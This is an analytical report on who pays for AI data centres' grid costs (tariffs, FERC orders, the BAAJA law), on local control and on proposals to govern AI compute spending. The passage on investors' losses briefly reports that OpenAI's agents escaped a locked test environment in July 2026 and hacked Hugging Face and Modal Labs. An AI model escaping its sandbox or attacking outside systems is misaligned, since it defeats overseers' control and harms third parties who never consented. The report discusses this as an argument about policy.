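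Utilities have to decide how much to build from uncertain forecasts. Roberts's *What should state policymakers do about data centers?* says that a single campus can add 15% to 20% to a utility's demand, and that new transmission lines take five to 15 years to build. Heatmap's *Washington Wants Data Centers to Bring Their Own Clean Energy* reported in February 2026 that a regional planning council estimated data centres and chip factories would add between 1,400 and 4,500 megawatts of demand in the north-western states by 2030. If utilities built for the higher figure and demand grew by the lower one, they would have about three times the new capacity they needed. Emily Moore of the Sightline Institute, a research group in Seattle, told Heatmap that customers "could be stuck holding the bag".

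Data centres can also raise the price of the power itself. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and about 67 million people, holds auctions that pay power plants for being available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt a day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed well over half of the later auction's cost to data centres. Households in the region pay more even if every data centre covers the full cost of its own connection.

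### What a large-load tariff changes

A large-load tariff sets special electricity terms for very large customers, to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. State regulators approved 29 of these tariffs in 2025, and another 77 were pending in 36 states, according to Smart Electric Power Alliance figures that Mondaq cites.

In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission ordered a well-known tariff of this kind for AEP Ohio, the utility that later joined the Pike County project. Each new data centre above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up. It must also prove that it can afford this, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project or cannot meet its obligations. After the tariff took effect, requests for data-centre connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some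 developers may have gone to other states, but the drop suggests that many requests had been speculative.

The table applies an 85% minimum to the invented utility and assumes that the data centre is supposed to pay all of the $450 million in costs it causes. The amounts shown are what each household pays per year towards lines and plants.

| What happens | Same price for everyone | Large-load tariff |
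|---|---|---|
| The data centre runs as planned | $700 | $600 |
| It uses half the planned electricity | $840 | $668 |
| It closes but keeps making minimum payments | Not applicable | $668 |
| It closes and pays nothing | $1,050 | $1,050 |

The outcome in the last row could still happen under a tariff if the contract ended after 12 years, with 18 years of equipment costs remaining. It could also happen if the customer went bankrupt, because the utility could then collect only as much of the exit fee as a court allowed.

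A deposit protects other customers better because the utility already holds the money, but the protection depends on the deposit's size. Xcel Energy's proposed tariff in Colorado, filed in April 2026, would require about $600,000 in upfront commitments, Mondaq reports. That might discourage applications from developers who aren't serious, but it would pay for very little of a power line. Xcel also wants developers to finance the generation and transmission they need, which would do more to protect households.

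Another gap in AEP Ohio's tariff is that the minimum payments do not affect the PJM auction price. They cover only the company's lines, because it delivers electricity to these customers but does not generate it.

### The Pledge and the federal regulator

The federal government began to press for similar terms in January 2026, when the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on principles for $15 billion of new power generation. Data centres would pay for it over 15 years "whether they show up and use the power or not", according to an Energy Department fact sheet quoted in Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats*.

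On 4 March 2026 President Trump issued the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven large cloud and AI companies accepted. They made five promises:

- to pay for all the new power generation their data centres need
- to pay in full for the grid upgrades that serve them
- to negotiate separate electricity rates, with minimum payments whatever they use
- to invest in local hiring and training
- to plan with grid operators and, where feasible, lend their backup generators in emergencies.

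Nobody can enforce the Pledge, which sets no penalties and gives customers no right to sue. It will probably matter indirectly, according to Mondaq, because the proclamation calls the promises national policy and consumer advocates can cite them when a state commission sets rates. In July the White House extended the Pledge to 187 utilities, electric cooperatives and developers, along with 23 governors, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*.

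The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, can write binding rules. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for very large customers or propose better ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the replies, which are still proposals. New England's operator proposes a cost recovery agreement with an exit fee, and would require customers who need guaranteed service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would cap what the whole region pays toward a customer's upgrades at $500,000 a megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

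Any customer above 50 megawatts reaches the $25 million limit. A one-gigawatt campus with a single connection and $500 million of upgrades would therefore pay $475 million itself. It could spread the payments, backed by financial security, over as long as 40 years, a period that fits the life of the equipment better than Ohio's 12 years.

A data centre that generates its own power but stays connected to the grid may draw almost nothing for months and pay little, then need the grid to meet its full demand when its own plant fails. To address this, PJM proposes that a customer may subtract no more than 50 megawatts of its own generation from its calculated grid use, with some exemptions. The Energy Department also wants PJM to track which projects companies delay, shrink or cancel, so that those companies pay for the generation built for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections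 from large load costs*).

FERC cannot finish the job alone. It approves the cost of transmission, but each state decides how its own retail customers share that cost.

### Two bills in Congress

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. The bill would have told state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of the upgrades they need, even after they close. States would have had two years to decide and could have declined. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, called it "basically a voluntary structure", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026).

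Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate, where 57 senators voted for it and 43 against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported that they argued the bill was mostly election messaging. Senator Heinrich had a stronger bill of his own under negotiation.

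That bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, is now law. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on 3 December, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Most of the Act speeds up permits for pipelines, power lines and other projects. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which analysed the text before the Senate vote, describes its rules for data centres:

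- A utility may not pass on to other customers any cost that it bears only because a data centre of 20 megawatts or more connected. This covers power plants as well as lines.
- Payments continue if the data centre closes early.
- Before building, the utility must obtain financial assurances or contributions large enough to cover the cost.
- States may charge data centres more than they cost and use the surplus to lower other bills. They may also give connections to the projects that help other customers most, instead of serving applicants in order.

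These protections apply only to data centres that connect after the Act became law. FERC must also change how it prices transmission for data centres. Its final rule could come as late as May 2029, and by then six of the seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI surveyed should be running. Pearce (2026) writes in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay* that existing data centres must pay their share too. This seems true of the transmission rules but not of the 20-megawatt protections.

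Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). That averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. Electricity also made up only about 5% of the yearly cost in the earlier one-gigawatt example, which included the chips and buildings, so the Act may protect households without slowing construction much.

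The protections may already be shrinking. On 3 December the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centres used mainly for internet access and communications from paying for some grid upgrades. The environmental law group Earthjustice says the exemption might cover all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT, though it calls the effect uncertain. According to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a blog post opposing the bill, the House will probably vote on 8 December, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority to pass.

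### The charge of a hidden bailout

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the Act a covert bailout partly because of these protections. They object that developers do not have to pay in advance, because utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs. The owner on paper is often a shell company that shields the large company behind it. Several telecommunications companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer expect households to pay for unused power lines if AI developers go bankrupt too.

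Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the Act, responds in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that the Act keeps families from paying when a data centre closes or never opens, and that its safeguards go beyond those in many states.

Who is right in this dispute depends on which assurances regulators accept. At 8% interest, the hypothetical utility's $450 million a year would pay for about $5 billion of equipment. A bank's letter of credit for that sum would pay out even if the data centre's owner went bankrupt. A parent company's guarantee would be only as good as the parent's finances, and a shell company's promise would be worth almost nothing. If regulators accept weak promises, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer could be right about who pays. But households in states with no safeguards of their own already faced that risk, so the Act is more likely to reduce it than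 to create it.

Other parts of the Act help developers. The environmental group NRDC opposed the Act, though it accepted that data centres will pay for grid upgrades. In *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, NRDC objects that a project may now fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the old limit. It also says that judges can no longer halt a project on public land when the government skips the required environmental review. The administration is considering about 35 data centres on such land. Opponents now generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to WHYY's *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*.

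Supporters and opponents also disagree over gas. The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech* argues that making grid power more expensive for data centres will push them to build their own gas plants. Evergreen Action replies that developers build those plants because they cannot get grid power soon enough. Permitting can take up to 17 years for a long transmission line but under three for a gas pipeline, and the Act should narrow that gap. Evergreen's argument is stronger for the 2030s, because most lines permitted under the Act will come too late for data centres due by 2028.

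### What local officials can decide

Developers often need a council to rezone farmland before they can build a data centre on it. The council usually holds a public hearing first, which is the neighbours' best chance to object. The council can refuse, or set conditions on noise, water use and backup generators. State agencies handle most air and water permits, and they normally have to approve an applicant that meets the technical standards, even if the project is unpopular.

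Local powers vary widely between states. Texas counties generally cannot zone land, so Grimes County could not have used zoning to keep Terafab out. Its officials were still reviewing construction permits in early December 2026.

Local governments can also offer tax abatements, which reduce a project's taxes for several years. SpaceX applied to a Texas programme that generally halves, for ten years, the value on which a large new plant pays school operating taxes. For a hypothetical $10 billion plant taxed at 0.7%, that would save the owner $35 million a year. The governor and the local school district must both agree. The district has little reason to refuse, because the state's funding formula largely replaces its lost revenue at the expense of taxpayers across Texas.

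Tax abatements can be worth offering. Heatmap reported that rural communities in eastern Washington used tax revenue from earlier data centres to pay for schools and hospitals. But a data centre employs few people once it is running, so a town that waives most of the tax loses most of the benefit.

Residents often learn about a project late because officials have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres. Developers have a reasonable motive, since landowners raise their prices when they hear who is buying. But an official who cannot name the company, its water needs or its power supply cannot fully answer questions at a hearing. By the time the details come out, the council may be days from voting.

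### Moratoria and blocked projects

Some governments have tried to pause all large projects while they write better rules. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July telling state agencies to hold back permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until they finish an environmental study, according to POWER. Fourteen states were considering moratoria or bans that month.

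Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of projects that local opposition helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and $46 billion that it helped delay. In the following three months, the two together came to $98 billion. The count uses the developers' announced values, so it includes projects that might never have been built even without opposition. A delayed project may still open, or move to a county with weaker rules.

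A local ban can protect a town's water and quiet, but the main argument against it is that the project may move next door and have the same effect on regional power prices. A statewide pause is harder to avoid and gives regulators time to write tariffs before the utility starts building. It also means losing investment and tax revenue, which is why most states do not want a permanent ban, Roberts writes. In a Brookings article summarised by PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Klaus treat temporary moratoria as an open question and put more weight on binding long-term payments in case the shortage of computing capacity ends.

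### What the public thinks

In a March 2026 Gallup poll of about 1,000 American adults, 71% opposed building AI data centres in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. People tend to oppose a building more when it is near their home, so the result does not show that seven in ten want to stop the industry.

In November an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. The result combines AI with data centres and doesn't show which way voters leaned. Ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters decided on a specific text that would take effect. The Nation, in an article opposing the permitting bill, wrote that local limits or bans passed by wide margins almost everywhere they were on the ballot. But such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already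 organised.

Some Democrats want to give residents better information. A House bill that Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026 would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish the reports without confidential business information. A 2024 Senate bill would have made reporting voluntary. Broadband Breakfast reported that the new bill sets no amount for fines and would let the EPA impose one only when a report was six months late. Barragán sits on one of the committees that will handle the bill after Democrats take over the House in January. The reports would cover only working data centres, so a council deciding whether to approve a new site would have to rely on figures from similar sites elsewhere.

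## Whether the public should have a say over the spending itself

In the United States, companies and their investors decide how much to spend on AI. A council can turn down a data centre over its noise or water use, and a state commission can make its operator pay for power lines, but neither controls overall spending. Some politicians, researchers and AI executives think the public should share in that decision, because the spending affects people who never agreed to it.

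### Few people in control

A handful of people run the companies that spend the most. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said in March 2026 that voters need far more than voluntary assurances from "Big Tech oligarchs", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Anthropic's share structure partly supports his complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the founders together hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The people who bought about $79 billion of shares in November therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

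Computing power is spread more widely than AI development. Epoch AI estimates that most of it probably goes to users other than the developers of the most advanced models, so no single developer could cut the others off from it. But the largest cloud companies own much of the capacity and hold stakes in developers that rent it. Competition between these companies may keep prices down, but it doesn't give them a reason to spend less.

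### Whether large bills hurry models to market

A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and still has to pay for its computers. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends largely on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that if he ordered $1 trillion of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

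According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX's AI business alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. All its commitments for the year from October 2026 average $5.9 billion a month, compared with third-quarter revenue of $5.6 billion a month. At that level of revenue, a safety delay that cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales would leave it almost $0.6 billion a month worse off.

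In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself. He accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

Companies' conduct only partly supports this view. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safety protections without fully defining the fourth, though it had promised in 2023 to do that first, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024. The episode shows that a company can loosen a voluntary promise, but it came before most of Anthropic's big contracts, so it doesn't show that the bills from such contracts were the cause.

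Companies have also recently accepted delays. OpenAI paused some training runs in August 2026, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026). In late September it held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

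These delays lasted weeks, though, and Anthropic could afford one because it had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments in June. A developer with disappointing sales would feel much more pressure to release its model. OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal plan in early December, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*. Nobody has yet seen a developer short of money hold back a model for months.

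### Whether governments can decide later

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a pause on new data centres to give lawmakers time to understand the risks. Their case depends partly on how hard it would be to reverse the construction. Power plants, transmission lines and buildings last for decades, and a government that wanted to close them would face owners and lenders with a great deal to lose.

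Chips are different, because a site needs new ones every few years to stay up to date. *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), a Freedom Bunker post strongly critical of Oracle, relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft has been switching off Nvidia chips it rented from Oracle under a 2023 deal because they no longer met its specifications. Oracle answered that it was renewing other contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Even if old chips keep their value, developers at the frontier keep buying new ones, so a government that failed to set conditions on one purchase could set them on the next, which it could not do with a gas plant.

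### Whether spending makes AI more dangerous

Other supporters of public control care less about the buildings than about the AI that companies develop in them. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He believes an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

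More computing power seems to bring more capable AI. In a comment published with the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wrote that researchers had found a way to turn "energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". Peter Gostev of Arena AI, which compares AI models, wrote on X that any new breakthrough in capability "probably came from throwing more compute at it", according to Axios.

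Total company spending is nevertheless a poor measure of the danger. If most computing serves other users, an across-the-board cut would mainly affect them, while a determined developer could move chips from its customers to its research.

### The case against public control

The simplest objection to giving the public a say is that investors chose the risk and will bear any loss. David Sacks relied on this argument when he ruled out a federal bailout in 2025, and share price movements since then have been consistent with it. On 4 December 2026, after the news about OpenAI's flat revenue, Oracle fell 9.4%, CoreWeave 12.2% and the chipmaker Cerebras 17.7%. Those losses fell only on people who own the shares, directly or through a pension.

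But investors do not bear every kind of loss. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had agreed to take part in the test. The objection is therefore a strong argument against limiting spending to protect shareholders, but a very weak one against limiting it to protect everyone else.

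Another worry is that officials would do the job badly. Several signers of the employees' letter share it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes any new powers will not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, though he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

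The American government's record as an investor is mixed. The Energy Department lost about $500 million on the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, but the carmaker Tesla repaid its $465 million federal loan in 2013, nine years early. Private investors also make large mistakes, as the telecommunications failures after the 1990s show. Officials could set a safety limit without predicting which data centres will make money, but they would need to know which AI systems are dangerous, and scientists cannot yet tell them that reliably.

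Delay also has drawbacks. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposes a pause and says that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and produced $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Those figures describe existing data centres, which would stay open. The cost of a pause would depend mostly on how much companies had already spent. Postponing a site that is still being planned costs little, but the owner of a site with its chips installed has to keep repaying the loans while it stands idle. Amodei also points to patients who would wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find. Nobody can estimate that harm with any confidence.

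President Trump refused to slow AI development because the United States is ahead of China, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a data-centre moratorium would be a "surrender flag". The Chinese government gave them some reason to think so when it dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook" and showed no interest in slowing down itself.

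That is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks or a duty to report large projects. American officials can also slow Chinese developers by restricting chip exports. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the restrictions, as Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter limits than Amodei, thinks the American lead is big enough to make the risk manageable. Without export limits, a pause on American construction might move some projects to the Gulf.

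### Why regulators look at computing capacity

The idea of regulating AI through its hardware took its best-known form in February 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why computing power is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI. They gave four reasons:

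- **People can detect it.** A large site's power use and cooling units give it away.
- **Sellers can withhold it.** A chip is a physical object, while anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it.
- **Officials can count it.** They can add up chips, and the calculations those chips perform.
- **Few companies supply it.** Officials would have to deal with little more than Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing towards useful work, or to enforce rules against dangerous projects. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control, and that better algorithms would gradually let developers do more with less computing.

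Developers still depend on that narrow supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay, calls it "a significant source of leverage" for governments that want to hold AI back. Sites have also become so large that hiding one is nearly impossible. But it has become harder to use the number of calculations in a training run as a warning sign, as a rough estimate shows:

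**time = T / (N × s × u)**

A one-gigawatt site would run about 750,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed, the site passes the European Union's threshold for extra duties, 10^25 calculations, in about nine hours and the threshold in California's law, 10^26, in about four days. Newer chips would take less time. Both thresholds once covered only a few exceptional models, but a developer with a site this size could cross them many times a year.

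CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign approaches, finds that lawmakers broadly agree on the outlines of regulation but not on definitions or on whom the rules should cover.

### Proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would enforce it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large computing sites | Owners report location, size and main users | Commerce Department | What the users do with the chips |
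| Advance notice of very large projects | Builders report plans before signing contracts | A federal agency, with fines for silence | Many small sites that add up to a large one |
| Licences or caps on training | Developers pass tests or stay under a limit | A testing agency with power to block | Progress from better algorithms; unforeseen dangers |
| Pause on new data centres | Builders stop until Congress passes AI laws | Not settled; probably federal agencies and courts | Research at existing sites and abroad |
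| Publicly owned computing | Taxpayers buy chips for researchers and public services | No enforcement needed | Everything private companies do |
| Public shares in returns | Companies or taxpayers put shares in a public fund or personal accounts | The Treasury | The pace of spending, which the public would then profit from |

A register would be the cheapest proposal, and the United States briefly had something like one. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report clusters of chips able to perform more than 10^20 calculations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s or roughly 130 megawatts. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since Epoch AI can identify perhaps half of the world's AI computing from public evidence, a register's main benefit would be to show who uses each site, which the House bill on environmental reporting would not do. Lenders'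 supervisors could also use the register to add up the debt that depends on each tenant.

Advance notice would come while a project's plans can still change. Since 1958, the Euratom Treaty has required nuclear companies to tell the European Commission about major new installations at least three months before signing their first supply contracts. The Commission then gives its opinion, but it cannot block the project under that procedure. A similar American rule for sites above, say, one gigawatt would have given the public a description of the Ohio campus months before Nvidia signed its guarantee. Companies would object that competitors and landowners could exploit the information, so an agency might have to keep part of it secret for a time.

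Licences and caps would act directly on dangerous development, but American agencies probably need a new law to impose them. No federal statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or the allocation of computing, according to AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing AI. A president could try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Trump could not use them for peacetime tariffs. Any agency enforcing the limits would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal testing proposal under which government evaluators could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if testing missed a deadline.

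Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that even a well-staffed agency could approve models one at a time, since nobody knows how to measure a model's future dangers reliably. They fear that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Their bill would need to define how such AI differs from today's models, which already outperform people at some tasks.

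A pause on new data centres would affect investment more than any other proposal. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. If upgrading includes installing new chips, the ban would gradually affect existing sites too. Otherwise, the pause might strengthen the companies Sanders wants to restrain, because they could keep replacing equipment at their existing sites and charge more while nobody could build competing ones.

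The midterm elections strengthened the position of the bill's supporters. On 17 November, Jim McGovern and two newly elected members called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new* (2026). McGovern, an original cosponsor, is the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor, and he would normally become its chair in January. But most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March, and Trump could veto the bill. Pauses by individual states are more likely in the near term.

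Giving the public a share of the returns would leave companies free to spend but pass part of the gains to citizens. Anthropic has proposed "capital accounts", along with wage insurance and a larger social safety net, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation under discussion for OpenAI, a 10% public stake would be worth $140 billion, or about $400 for each American. This sum would be modest compensation for people who lost their jobs to AI. The stake would also give the government a financial reason to oppose its own safety rules, a conflict that already exists on a smaller scale with its stake in Intel.

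### What a slowdown would mean for investors

In the employees' letter, 1,386 people at leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask companies to slow down now or to build less. But if governments ever used such tools, developers could end up paying for research capacity that they were not allowed to use as planned.

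*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds and a "speed limit". The speed limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. None of these measures would limit what a company may build or buy.

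Leaving one gigawatt idle for a 90-day wait would waste about $2.5 billion, based on the earlier figure of $10.2 billion a year. The real cost would probably be much lower, since the developer could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer legal wait would let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

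Safety thresholds could cost investors far more, because a developer that failed one might have to stop for a year or longer. Lenders would then ask whether a government order excuses a customer from paying. A dispute in New Mexico suggests how that argument might begin. According to Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*, Oracle invoked force majeure, a clause covering events beyond a company's control, when delays in securing power set back a data centre for OpenAI by a year. The news made lenders more cautious about other projects, including the Ohio campus. If Congress adopted thresholds, new contracts would probably have to say who pays during a stop.

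Anthropic may not accept such a stop without a law. Mowshowitz takes its share filing to mean that it will not slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors unless AI takes over much of its own development. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill the company had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on his principles one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be a fair test of that promise.

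### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union regulates AI models and data centres separately, and does not limit spending on either. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 calculations in training, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's sale. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year. These reports are close to a register of sites, but the published figures are mostly national totals. The Commission also plans a €20 billion fund to help finance several very large public-private computing centres.

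Britain has no general AI law and has concentrated on attracting private data centres, with special zones where projects get planning permission and power faster. Its publicly owned computing includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly a ninth of the number in one building at Abilene. Researchers who could never afford to rent a comparable one can use it without depending on a technology company. The machine is far too small to give the government any influence over the private market.

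China comes closest to directing the investment. In 2022 its government chose eight regions as national computing hubs, partly to move data centres to western provinces with cheap electricity. Officials also influence which chips state-funded sites may use, although companies such as Alibaba and Tencent still invest heavily independently. The results support some of the doubts about official judgment. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power. Local governments had encouraged the construction of many of these sites because they had growth targets to meet, and some investors had joined for the subsidies. The idle capacity is therefore better evidence against paying companies to build than against limiting what they build.
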